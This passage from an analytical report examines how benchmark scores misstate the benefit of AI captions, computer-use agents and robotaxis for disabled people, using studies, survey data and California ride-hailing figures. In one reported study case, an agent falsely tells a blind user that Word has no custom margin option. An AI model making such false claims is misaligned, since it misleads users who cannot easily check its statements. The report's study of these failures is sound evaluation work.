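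The pattern for captions was similar. Thirteen of 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users (24%) said a caption error had hurt them, compared with 14 of 315 nondisabled users (4%). With only 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users, the true rate for that group could plausibly be from 15% to 37%. One participant saw the wrong date for a citizenship ceremony, and another wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." Overall, 64% of caption users thought human captions were better than AI captions and 14% thought they were worse, which matters wherever AI captions replace human ones.

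Asking users how accurate a tool is doesn't solve the problem. In one survey, disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call image descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), although blind and low-vision users reported the most harm. The survey covers tools people had used by 2025, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. But people could then check less often, so harmful errors may fall more slowly than errors overall.

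### Agents that operate software

A computer-use agent takes an instruction such as "save this file as a PDF", examines the screen, and clicks and types until it judges the task complete. Task success is the share of tasks that end in the required state.

Small errors accumulate over the steps of a task, much as losses do along the access chain. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to recover, completes about 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95 to the tenth power). At 99% per step, it completes about 90%. A benchmark that tests single steps would show a gain of four points, while the share of tasks completed would rise by about thirty. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and it underestimates completion for an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes.

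Blind people could gain a lot from AI agents. They usually navigate menus by keyboard and use a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud or sends its contents to a braille display. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, mostly for everyday tasks such as editing documents and managing files. The agent ran on GPT-5, and the researchers later repeated the same commands with four other models. Four people then judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

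| Model | Version | Succeeded | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | October 2025 | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (7B) | 2025 | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 2025 | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

GPT-5 fully carried out 52.5% of commands and partly carried out another 34.3%, completing an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps in the partial cases. A benchmark that gave credit for completed steps would therefore score it at about 76% (52.5 + 0.683 × 34.3), although barely half the commands gave users what they had asked for. In one case, the agent opened the export menu and chose PDF but never pressed the final Save button. In another, it falsely told the user that Word had no custom margin option, a claim a sighted user could have checked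 by glancing at the menu.

The averages also hide a lot of variation. GPT-5 succeeded on 65% of commands in Calculator and 35% in OneNote, and at least one other model beat it in six of the 12 applications. Its four-point lead over Claude was not statistically significant. Kodandaram and colleagues give a confidence interval of 49.8% to 55.3% for GPT-5, but this treats the commands as independent. The commands came from eight people and included only 304 distinct requests, so the uncertainty about blind users in general must be much larger.

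The success rate covers only the tasks that participants chose to give the agent. The researchers encouraged them to issue at least ten commands a day, which may have produced some easy requests that nobody needed. Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some gave up on types of task after repeated failures. The rate is also weak evidence about the access gap, because the study didn't measure how often participants would have succeeded without the agent.

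*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) measured unaided performance. Eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each attempted the same 60 tasks on a Windows computer. Sighted participants succeeded on 99% of the tasks and took 92 seconds on average, while blind and low-vision participants succeeded on 85% and took 211 seconds. The gap in success rates was 14 points, and blind and low-vision participants failed about 18 times as often.

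The team also gave the tasks to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which succeeded on 78.3% of them. If blind users had given the agent every task while sighted users kept working by hand, the gap would have widened from 14 points to 21. If blind users had instead used the agent only for tasks they had failed themselves, and it had succeeded on those at the same rate, their success rate would have risen to about 97% (85 + 0.783 × 15), nearly closing the gap. That estimate is optimistic because the agent was weak on tasks involving several applications, which were also the hardest for the blind participants. Still, the same benchmark score is compatible with a wider gap or a much narrower one, depending on when people use the agent.

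All eight blind and low-vision participants failed to record a selected area of the screen because they didn't know the necessary keyboard shortcuts, while all eight sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse. An agent that could do this task reliably would remove a barrier that only blind and low-vision users face, even if its overall score were mediocre.

Comparing the two studies also shows how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 78.3% of tasks written by researchers, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 48.5% of commands issued by blind users. The studies also used different software to connect the model to the computer, so the gap doesn't mean that the newer model was worse. But a success rate from one set of tasks shouldn't be applied to another. Scores also depend on the website. In a test by AudioEye, which sells accessibility services,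 agents' completion rate on the least accessible site rose from 31% to 96% after repairs.

*Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility* (Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision people that compared browsing the web by conversation with browsing by screen reader. This comparison is more useful for judging benefit because many of them would otherwise use a screen reader. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) reports that task success and user experience were better with the conversational system, but cautions that it was a research prototype. The finding supports the idea that such tools can help, but it doesn't show how commercial agents perform on the open web.

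GPT-5 was about a year old when the diary study appeared in September 2026, and newer agents probably succeed more often on the same commands. A higher success rate would not fix the problems with the denominator or supply the missing comparison.

### The cost of checking

An unreliable tool can still save time if checking its work is cheap. Let *h* be the time a task takes by hand, *a* the time the agent takes, *k* the time needed to check the result, and *p* the chance that the agent succeeds. If the user catches every failure and then does the task by hand, the average time is:

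Time with the agent = *a* + *k* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

The agent saves time if *a* + *k* is less than *p* × *h*. Blind users have more time to save because tasks take them longer by hand, but checking also takes them longer. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues observed that blind participants waited for the screen reader to finish and then repeated an action to confirm it had worked, whereas sighted participants relied on what they could see.

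The table uses that study's average times for completing tasks by hand. It also assumes, using invented figures, that an agent takes 40 seconds and that checking the result takes a sighted user 10 seconds and a blind user 90.

| Average time per task | Blind or low-vision user | Sighted user | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 211 seconds | 92 seconds | 119 seconds | 2.3 |
| Agent succeeds 52.5% of the time | 230 seconds | 94 seconds | 136 seconds | 2.5 |
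| Agent succeeds 90% of the time | 151 seconds | 59 seconds | 92 seconds | 2.6 |

At the diary study's success rate, the agent wastes both users' time. At 90%, it saves the blind user a minute per task and narrows the absolute gap in time, but the relative gap grows because the sighted user saves a larger share of their time. Making the result easier to check would also help, though no task-success benchmark records that improvement. If the blind user's checking time fell from 90 seconds to 30, the average time in the last row would drop to 91 seconds and the ratio to 1.5.

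Users can skip the check and accept some wrong results, or they can ask another person, as the participant with the topical medication decided to do in future. Asking someone takes the helper's time and reduces the user's privacy. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of image-description users said they would rather have an AI tool than a human read sensitive material to them, provided the tool didn't save or share the images. These people lose much of the benefit they wanted if a human must always confirm the tool's output.

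The effort people must make before they can use a tool also matters. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used AI captions daily, 47% had to set them up or request them at least half the time.

Participants in the diary study wanted agents whose work was easier to supervise. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Others wanted explanations of an unfamiliar menu, or instructions for doing the task themselves next time. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) tested a tool of this sort, AskEase, which uses GPT-5 to guide screen-reader users. On 45 tasks from a standard benchmark, it had a reported success rate of 96.6%, with up to three extra rounds of help when needed. An agent built on GPT-4V, a 2023 model, had scored 19.5% on the benchmark by itself. The two figures measure different things, because AskEase leaves the user to carry out the steps. That may suit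 someone who wants to learn Excel better than someone who just wants a form completed.

### Mondal and Bhardwaj's argument

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that the whole field of generative AI relies too heavily on benchmarks. It collects 28 cases from education, software, health care and law in which a system scored well but fell short in use, and identifies three recurring failures.

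"Proxy displacement" means treating a convenient measure as if it were what matters. An American health algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate their need, and at the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. "Temporal collapse" means mistaking short-term or assisted performance for lasting ability. Some mental-health chatbots reduce symptoms over two or three weeks, but the evidence of longer-term benefit is weak. "Distributional concealment" occurs when an average hides a group that does badly. For example, the average gain from personalised learning software can hide that weaker students gain much less than stronger ones.

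Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility instead, which they define as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal through using the system:

Utility = capability after − capability before

Capability consists of several measures, which can include decision quality, safety and how much a person retains. Evaluators should report these separately for each kind of user, goal and setting. The baseline can be the person's ability before they first used the system, or their unassisted ability at the time of measurement.

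None of the 28 cases concerns an accessibility tool, so the evidence above is a new test. Proxy displacement fits it well. Two small examples are the caption that drops "not" and the agent that scores 76% on individual steps but completes 52.5% of its tasks. Distributional concealment also fits, because success varied widely between applications and errors affected blind and sighted people differently.

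Temporal collapse fits assistive tools less well. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluations to include how people perform without the AI after using it. This makes sense for a student learning to program, but captions aren't meant to improve a deaf person's hearing. An assistive tool matters mostly for what people can do while they have it, which corresponds to "performance" in the WHO classification. Unassisted ability still matters if the tool might fail or disappear. A blind office worker who stops practising keyboard commands could be stuck when their subscription to an AI agent ends.

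Mondal and Bhardwaj say their results show a "systematic" gap between benchmarks and usefulness, but they looked for cases in which the two diverged. A list of failures can show that a problem exists in several fields, but not how common it is, because it leaves out systems whose good scores led to good results. Several of the cases, including the health-cost algorithm, don't involve generative AI.

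Mondal and Bhardwaj call utility a "counterfactual" change, but subtracting before from after doesn't by itself establish what caused the change. Suppose blind users' task success rises from 85% to 92% in the six months after an agent arrives. The users may also have gained experience, and the software maker may have labelled its menus properly. Using people's unassisted ability at the same date as the baseline removes some of these problems, but it may still be the wrong comparison, since a person without the agent might have asked a colleague. Mondal and Bhardwaj do recommend comparing people working alone, AI working alone and people working with AI. If researchers assign people or tasks to these conditions at random, the comparison can identify the agent's effect.

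Utility also has to cover both groups before it can answer questions about a gap. When capability is a success rate, the relationship is simple:

Change in the absolute gap = comparison group's average utility − target group's average utility

Measuring utility in the field is slow, so Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest simulating users with AI models calibrated against real data. Accessibility research shows why the calibration is essential. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues restricted their agent to the keyboard, as a rough approximation of screen-reader use, its success rate fell from 78.3% to 41.7%. Blind and low-vision participants succeeded on 85% of the same tasks. An evaluator who used the restricted agent to simulate these participants would have underestimated their unaided success rate by more than 40 points, and so might have greatly overestimated the benefit of a new tool.

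### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are usually faster and cheaper than human studies, and their results are easier to compare. To compare four more models, Kodandaram and colleagues replayed the commands they had already collected in their field study. Repeating the study would have taken another 12 weeks of work from eight people, whose commands would have changed each time. Replaying the commands gave every model the same test, but it couldn't show how users might have phrased later commands differently after seeing another model fail.

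Models change quickly, but benchmarks are fast enough to run on every version. A developer can use them to catch an update that makes captions worse for people with unusual speech. Benchmarks can also cover dangerous cases, such as misread drug doses, without putting anyone at risk. And they help engineers find what to fix. In the diary study, 24.6% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts involved actions that didn't match what was on the screen, and 21.4% involved controls hidden behind other menus.

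Mondal and Bhardwaj accept much of this. They consider benchmarks valuable for quick iteration and low-stakes tracking, and they answer the complaint about cost by saying that failed deployments are expensive too. For systems with serious consequences, they call benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence of utility". They seem right that it isn't sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong. An agent that scores poorly on average can still be useful if it can record part of a screen for someone who has no other way to do it.

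### Showing that a score predicts an outcome

Researchers could use a benchmark score in place of an outcome if they showed that the score predicts the outcome. For captions, they could take one recording of a nurse's instructions, caption it at several error rates, randomly assign deaf viewers to the versions, and ask the viewers what they would do next. Using a single recording matters because background noise raises the error rate and also makes speech harder to follow for viewers who listen as well as read. Across different recordings, scores and comprehension could therefore be correlated even if correcting the captions made little difference.

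The researchers should also test captions that have the same word error rate but get different words wrong. If 95% of viewers understand one caption with a 10% error rate and only 40% understand another with the same rate, word error rate doesn't measure most of what affects comprehension. A count of preserved meanings might predict comprehension better, and the same experiment could compare the two scores.

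For agents, the test would be whether blind people complete more of the tasks they set out to do when given an agent with a higher benchmark score. The count should include tasks they would otherwise avoid, and someone independent should check that the results are correct. Researchers should also record how much time and outside help each person needed.

A relationship between benchmark scores and completed tasks should predict results for tools that researchers didn't use to establish it, and it should hold within the target group. Sighted people may benefit from an agent that is right 80% of the time because they spot the errors, while blind people may need 95%. A rise from 70% to 80% would then help sighted users but change little for blind users, widening the gap. Researchers would also have to retest the relationship periodically, because developers who optimise for a score can raise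 it without improving anything else.

### What developers evaluate

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing AI models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for seven kinds of social-impact evaluation, including bias, privacy, and differences in performance between groups of people. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining in some areas, including bias. Outside evaluators covered bias and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. In interviews, developers indicated that they give social-impact disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help with product adoption or legal compliance.

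That study examines properties of models before anyone deploys them for a particular purpose. It deliberately excludes effects on people and society, so it doesn't show how often a hospital or benefits agency measures outcomes. But a deployer who relies on the developer's report will often find no results broken down by group, let alone results for deaf or blind users.

Interviews inside one large technology company suggest some reasons. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, spoke with 25 people who worked on AI products there, including engineers, data scientists and safety analysts. The interviewees' work on responsible AI tended to pay less attention to disability than to other identity categories. Some described projects that nobody had tested with disabled people, and staff often relied on informal volunteer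 groups to get disabled users' needs considered. Interviewees also reported gaps in the company's data about disabled users, and without that data the company could not calculate a separate score for them. The researchers recruited partly through accessibility mailing lists, so the interviewees may have known more about these problems than most of their colleagues.

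## People missing from the data on robotaxis and ride-hailing

An analyst who measures completed trips instead of model scores will still get the wrong answer if the denominator, the group of people used to calculate the rate, is wrong. Companies usually use their own customers, because those are the people in their records. This leaves out everyone who dropped off the access chain earlier, perhaps because no car served their town, the fare was too high or they couldn't get through the door.

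Suppose only 10 of every 100 wheelchair users can manage the high step on a taxi firm's vans, and nine of those ten are happy with the ride. The firm can truthfully report 90% satisfaction among its customers who use wheelchairs, although it satisfies only 9% of wheelchair users. If it buys vans with an even higher step that only two of the 100 can manage, and both are happy, reported satisfaction rises to 100%.

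### Who had ridden in a robotaxi

This problem arises with robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver. *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,735 American adults that the American Foundation for the Blind ran from July to October 2025. Of these adults, 165 had ridden in an autonomous vehicle. The experience was fully accessible according to 65% of the disabled riders and 75% of the nondisabled riders. The difference was not statistically significant, so a company could cite these figures as evidence that its cars serve disabled people about as well as nondisabled people.

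Of the 159 participants with physical disabilities, only nine had ever ridden in such a vehicle. The published figures imply that 61 of the 94 disabled riders, or 65%, called the ride fully accessible. The rate among the other 85 riders would be 61% if all nine physically disabled riders were among those 61, and 72% if none were. The overall figure is therefore compatible with all nine finding the ride fully accessible or none of them doing so. Some or all of the nine may also have had disabilities that don't require a wheelchair, so the 65% is nearly useless as evidence about wheelchair users.

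Heydarian and colleagues think few physically disabled people had ridden in autonomous vehicles because many cannot get into them. Passengers have to find the car, get in, secure any wheelchair or walker and get out again without a driver's help, and current models generally lack ramps, lifts and restraints that a wheelchair user can operate alone. That explanation is plausible, but the survey figures alone don't prove it. Robotaxis ran in only a few cities, and just 11% of nondisabled participants had tried an autonomous vehicle, compared with 6% of those with physical disabilities. Only 159 participants had physical disabilities, so chance could account for some of that difference. Of those 159, 68 did not drive, so many of the people missing from the ride ratings might have gained a lot from a car they could board.

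The table separates blind and low-vision riders from the other disabled riders, whose rate follows from the published totals.

| Riders | Number | Called the ride fully accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Blind or low-vision | 35 | 49% |
| Other disabled | 59 | 75% |
| Nondisabled | 71 | 75% |

Blind and low-vision riders accounted for the whole difference between disabled and nondisabled riders. Their rate was 49%, compared with 75% for all sighted riders, a statistically significant difference. The sample included only 35 of them, though, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 64%. The "other disabled" riders did as well as nondisabled ones, but nearly all of them had conditions that don't prevent someone from getting into a car.

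Blind and low-vision riders had trouble finding the car, missed having sounds to guide them, and worried about where it would drop them off. One rider had been dropped off "nowhere near my actual destination" too many times to count. A company that logs a trip as complete when the passenger gets out would count each of those rides as a success.

The survey also wasn't representative of the country, since 21% of participants were blind or had low vision and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree. About 41% of the riders said they had ridden in a "self-driving Tesla", which could include private cars with someone in the driver's seat, so their answers may not describe robotaxis. Only riders answered the question about cost, and 22% of disabled riders and 14% of nondisabled riders said they couldn't afford to ride again. Both figures leave out anyone who couldn't afford a first ride, and Heydarian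 and colleagues note that disabled Americans in general have lower incomes than the disabled people they surveyed.

### Guide dogs and wheelchairs

A robotaxi can remove one disabled person's main barrier and leave another's in place. Ride-hailing drivers sometimes refuse passengers with guide dogs. The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) describes these refusals as a growing problem and cites research in which some guide-dog users expected to go without a dog once their current one retired. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse them. Only the target group faces this barrier, so removing it can narrow the access gap.

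The testimony doesn't give a refusal rate, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A drop in refusals also wouldn't necessarily mean that drivers were behaving better, because a passenger who gives up her guide dog can no longer be refused for having one.

A passenger who cannot leave a wheelchair needs a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV), which a person can enter and ride in while seated in the chair. The passenger usually also needs someone to fasten the chair down, and a robotaxi has no driver to do it. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*, reports that no wheelchair-accessible car meets the specifications of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Electric cars are harder to make accessible because their batteries sit in the floor, where a ramp would go. Amazon's Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch, but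 it can't take wheelchairs either. Tesla says it is developing an accessible model, but an activist who asked for a timeline had received no reply by September 2026.

The Zoox fleet may soon be much larger. A federal exemption granted on 30 July 2026 allows the company to deploy up to 2,500 of its vehicles a year, according to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, an article in the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy.

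Even a car with a ramp must stop beside a raised kerb, because a ramp lowered to street level is too steep to be safe. One participant in the foundation's survey, who uses a power wheelchair, pointed this out after trying a demonstration vehicle with a ramp.

A single rate for all disabled passengers would hide this split. If robotaxis raised the share of guide-dog users who get a ride from 70% to 90% but left the share of wheelchair users who do at 40%, the combined rate for two groups of equal size would rise from 55% to 65%.

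### Waymo's substitute and the disputes of 2026

Waymo offers people who can't ride in its driverless cars a wheelchair-accessible vehicle with a human driver. Its help page *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles* describes three arrangements. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, passengers can request the vehicle in the app after changing a setting. In Phoenix, they phone Waymo's support line, which orders one. For Las Vegas, the page lists the phone numbers of three taxi companies.

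These arrangements produce different data. An accessible trip in San Francisco may appear in Waymo's records as a completed ride, but a human drives the vehicle, so an analyst should count it separately from driverless rides. If a wheelchair user in Las Vegas calls a taxi company and waits 90 minutes, Waymo may never learn of the trip, and its average wait time for the city will not include the delay.

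There was also a legal dispute in Las Vegas. On 20 August 2026, Nevada's transport regulator approved paid driverless services by Waymo, Tesla and Uber-owned Aviari. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first year and the others up to 1,000 each, and all three must meet accessibility requirements before they carry passengers.

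Six days later Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, petitioned the regulator to halt Waymo's launch. Fitzgerald reports that Nevada law requires driverless companies to provide WAVs on request. Waymo had no contract with a company that could supply them, but said it would comply with state requirements. The regulator said it didn't have to respond to petitions once it had made a decision, although Fitzgerald notes that state law allows 15 days to seek a reversal. *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026) reported that Waymo opened to the public around the city's main strip on 14 September.

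Even if Nevada's lawyers find that a list of taxi numbers satisfies the law, the list could still leave a large access gap. Brickl also complained that substitute rides can cost more and take longer to arrive. An evaluator would need to compare the price and wait for each substitute trip with those for a driverless trip over the same route.

When Washington DC debated a bill to authorise driverless services, the American Foundation for the Blind wanted the city to allow them. It asked the council to require apps and controls that blind people can use, accessible emergency communications, and a growing number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles that would eventually be driverless. It urged the council to act before thousands of vehicles were on the road. In its testimony, the foundation said that only 49% of blind riders found the vehicle fully accessible, but did not mention that this figure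 was based on 35 people. It did warn, as most people who cite such figures do not, that few people with mobility disabilities had ridden.

In an August 2026 letter to Waymo, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) lists safety measures that must be accessible to all passengers, including people with limited mobility or impaired vision. One measure is making sure customers can safely identify, enter and leave the car they requested, but Waymo's driverless cars still don't have ramps.

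### What California's ride-hailing data leave out

California also has several years of figures on WAV trips booked through Uber and Lyft, whose software matches passengers with human drivers rather than driverless cars. Seamless Bay Area's *California's Access for All program* explains that the scheme excludes robotaxis because none was in commercial service when legislators created it in 2018. The data are still useful here because they include a comparison group and because robotaxi statistics could easily have the same omissions.

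Under the scheme, called Access for All, companies collect ten cents on every ride-hailing trip. They can keep some of this money to cover what they spend on WAV service in a county if that service meets the regulator's standards for the quarter. Local agencies can claim the rest.

CPUC's *2024 Annual Benchmark Report* (2025) gives an encouraging headline figure. Companies completed 37,879 WAV trips between July 2022 and June 2023, and 91,056 in the following year. (The commission calls this a 240% increase, but the second figure is 2.4 times the first, which makes the increase 140%.)

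Some of that growth may come from fuller reporting. In the first of the two years, companies had to report only on counties where they were asking to keep the money. Uber made no such request in the first quarter of 2023 and reported no data. Its published waits for Los Angeles, the state's largest market, are missing from the second quarter of 2022 through the first quarter of 2023. They resume in the next quarter, when the statewide count was nearly twice the previous record. In July 2023, at the start of the second year, the commission began requiring data from every county. The published totals don't show how many of the extra trips were new rather than newly reported.

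The same rule affected the figures on waiting times. The commission says companies do not report data on counties where they missed the standards, so the published waits come mostly from places where service was good enough. In Alameda County, Uber's median WAV wait was 16 minutes in spring 2022, within the 25-minute benchmark, but the later entries are blank. Service may have worsened, Uber may have withdrawn it, or Uber may not have asked for the money.

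The gap in waiting times did not shrink steadily even where data exist. The table shows how many minutes longer, on average, WAV passengers waited than other passengers.

| County | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| San Francisco | 11 | 10 | 8 |

These comparisons stop before the year in which trips more than doubled, so they can't show whether the gap narrowed as the service grew. Uber's median WAV wait in Los Angeles fell from 24 minutes in early 2022 to 17 in spring 2024. The report has no later figure for Uber's other passengers, but if their median had stayed at 9 minutes, the gap would have roughly halved.

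The gap in completed trips was much larger. In the year to June 2024, companies completed 60% of requests for wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) and 96% of other requests, so WAV requests failed ten times as often. In the three counties where companies asked to keep the money, the WAV rate was 68%, so it must have been below 60% elsewhere.

A company's overall completion rate would barely reflect any of this. Uber says WAV requests make up less than 1% of ride-hailing demand. If they made up exactly 1%, the overall rate would be 95.6%, and if every WAV request failed, it would fall only to 95.0%.

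### Requests, trips and people who stopped asking

Disability groups challenged the commission's choice of denominator. The 2018 law sets a minimum standard for response times for "80 percent of WAV trips requested", but the commission applied the 80% to completed trips when it decided which companies could skip the fee for a year. According to Streetsblog California's *The Controversy Over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service by Uber and Lyft* (2022), even under the strictest completion requirement, 75% of requests, a company could qualify when only 60% of requests (80% of 75%) brought a car on time.

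The commission rejected the challenge in June 2022, partly because it came too late. It also argued that a car that never arrives has no response time, and that a separate completion standard already penalises such failures. Leaving these trips out of response times is defensible in a rule that has both standards, but it gives a poor picture of what passengers experience, because a company can improve its median wait by failing to serve the people who would have waited longest.

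One solution, raised as a question in Streetsblog California, is to treat the wait for a car that never comes as infinite. In Los Angeles in the year to June 2024, the median wait for completed WAV trips was between 17 and 21 minutes, depending on the company and quarter, and four-fifths of completed trips had a car within 24 to 29 minutes. But companies completed only 66% of WAV requests, so only about 53% of all WAV requests produced a car within that time. Including the uncompleted requests therefore raises the median wait to roughly 24 to 29 minutes. This estimate is rough because it applies the county's completion rate to both companies, whose own rates may differ. The same adjustment would hardly change the median for other passengers, because companies completed nearly all of those passengers' requests.

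The number of requests is also an imperfect denominator because passengers often send several before they take a WAV trip, as Uber points out in its filing for the second quarter of 2026, *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026). Suppose ten people want a ride. Six get a car on their first request, two get one on their third, and two give up after two requests. They have made 16 requests and taken eight trips, so the company completed 50% of requests, although 80% of the people got a ride.

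Cancellations are also ambiguous. Passengers cancelled 25% of WAV requests in the year to June 2024. If all of them had changed plans, the fair completion rate would be 60 out of 75, or 80%. If all of them had given up waiting, it would be 60%. Uber's filing also lists "0" for WAV passengers who failed to show up. The company says it has no reliable data on these passengers and entered "0" instead of "N/A" to make the commission's analysis easier. Averaging that column would therefore give a no-show rate of zero, when the actual rate is unknown.

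Data on requests and trips leave out people who have stopped requesting rides or never started. Uber describes demand for WAV trips as "extremely low", but requests measure demand for the service as it is, including its price and reliability. Other figures suggest a much greater need for accessible transport. Los Angeles County's paratransit service, which carries disabled people who book ahead, had 121,000 registered riders and made more than 2.1 million trips in the second half of 2025, according to the transit agency Metro (2026). Ride-hailing companies received 152,159 WAV requests in all of California in the year to June 2024. Many paratransit riders don't use wheelchairs, and Seamless Bay Area notes that paratransit is generally cheaper, so not all of these trips would have been ride-hailing trips if WAV service were better. But the figures do show that a low number of app requests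 doesn't mean disabled people seldom want to travel.

About 2.1 million Californians have difficulty walking or climbing stairs. Many of them don't need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, but this count is a better starting point than a list of customers, and the commission uses it to discuss potential demand. Because the fee that funds accessible rides comes from ride-hailing trips, counties with few trips raise very little. More than 20,000 people across seven rural counties have these difficulties, at least a tenth of the population in each, but the seven counties together had less than $1,000 available for accessible rides.

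The 2024 annual report is the latest the commission has listed. CPUC's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Access for All Program* (2025), a fact sheet with figures to June 2025, gives a total of 199,343 ride-hailing WAV trips since 2019. It does not include wait times, completion rates or a comparison group. The total is also hard to reconcile with the annual report. The two years discussed above account for 128,935 trips, which leaves at most 70,408 for the year to June 2025, even if companies completed none in the program's first three years. Either trips fell by more than a fifth or the two documents use different counting methods.

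Newer data exist for some counties. In the second quarter of 2026, Uber completed 78.7% of WAV requests in San Francisco and 73.5% in San Mateo, and completed trips were up 26% from a year earlier in both. Uber asked to keep the money only in those two counties, which are home to about 4% of the Californians who have difficulty walking. It did not ask to keep the money in Los Angeles, which is home to 26% of them, though Lyft (2026) did for the last quarter of 2025.

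The scheme will run until January 2032 under a law that CPUC says the governor signed in October 2025. But CPUC's *Decision Closing Proceeding* (2026) ended the rulemaking in which disability groups had contested the definitions, so a new challenge may have to wait until the commission opens another.

### Counting the missing people

The most direct remedy is to survey the population instead of the customers. Researchers would draw a random sample of disabled and nondisabled people in the area a service covers and ask about every trip they wanted to make in the past week, including trips they gave up on. They should offer the survey by phone and on paper, since an invitation sent through the app would miss the same people as the app's data. They also need to ask why people didn't ride, because a ramp would help someone whose wheelchair doesn't fit in the car but wouldn't change the mind of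 someone who dislikes robots.

Company logs can record details that people forget, although they can't include anyone who has never opened the app. A useful log would record each time someone looked for an accessible ride and found none, how long they waited before cancelling, whether the driver or the passenger cancelled, and whether the same person tried again soon after. Linking those attempts would distinguish people who got a ride on the third try from those who never got one. The log should also track passengers whom a company refers elsewhere, such as Waymo's wheelchair users in Las Vegas, and leave unknown values blank. California already collects several of these categories of data.

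Test riders can reveal what happens during a trip. A wheelchair user and a nondisabled person could request the same journey from the same corner at the same time, and a third tester could travel with a guide dog. Repeating this at randomly chosen times and places would let researchers compare refusal rates, waits and prices. The tests would also catch a driver who sees the dog, drives past and records the passenger as absent. The testers should include people who can't board the current vehicles. Heydarian and colleagues urge designers to consult such people early, because ordinary demonstrations and user tests exclude them.

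Some people will still be missing after all this, but an evaluator can calculate how much they could change a group's success rate. Let *q* be the share of the group whose outcome is known, and *s* the success rate among them.

- Worst case, in which everyone missing would have failed = *q* × *s*
- Best case, in which everyone missing would have succeeded = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*)

Suppose 1,000 wheelchair users in a city want a ride one week. Of these, 400 request one and 280 get it. Of 1,000 other people who want a ride, 950 request one and 912 get it. The outcome here is whether a person got a ride or would have got one if they had requested it.

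| Group | Success rate among those who asked | Worst case for the whole group | Best case for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 70% | 28% | 88% |
| Others | 96% | 91.2% | 96.2% |

The company's records show a gap of 26 points. Allowing for the missing people, the gap could be anywhere from 3.2 points (91.2 − 88) to 68.2 points (96.2 − 28). The range is wide because the evaluator has no data on 60% of the wheelchair users, which readers couldn't tell from the 26-point figure alone.

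A little information about the missing people can narrow the range a lot. If the evaluator contacts the 600 who didn't ask and finds that 300 of them live where no WAV operates, those 300 could not have got a ride, so the best case for wheelchair users falls from 88% to 58%. Even on the most favourable assumption about everyone else, the gap is now at least 33.2 points, larger than the gap in the company's records.

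The same method, applied to the foundation's survey, gives a range of 0% to 100% for the share of physically disabled people who would find a robotaxi fully accessible, because only nine of the 159 had tried one and their answers were not published separately. Among people who cannot leave their wheelchairs, the share is 0% even in the best case, because the design of Waymo's and Zoox's current driverless cars prevents them from riding.

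## Estimating what would have happened without the AI

An access gap can change after a launch for reasons unrelated to the AI, even when the denominator includes the right people. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the AI.

### The gap effect

Statisticians describe this problem with two potential outcomes for each person. Let *Y*(1) be a person's outcome if the AI is in place and *Y*(0) the same person's outcome if it isn't, scored 1 for getting a needed visit and 0 for going without. The AI's effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so evaluators estimate group averages, taking the missing half from other people or another time. For an access gap, the quantity they want is:

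Gap effect = average effect on the target group − average effect on the comparison group

As long as the target group is behind, a positive gap effect means the absolute gap is smaller than it would have been without the AI, and a negative effect means it is larger.

The table shows invented success rates at clinics that installed an AI assistant and at similar clinics that didn't.

| Clinics | Target group | Comparison group | Gap |
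|---|---|---|---|
| All clinics, before | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| With AI, after | 60% | 86% | 26 points |
| Without AI, after | 57% | 82% | 25 points |

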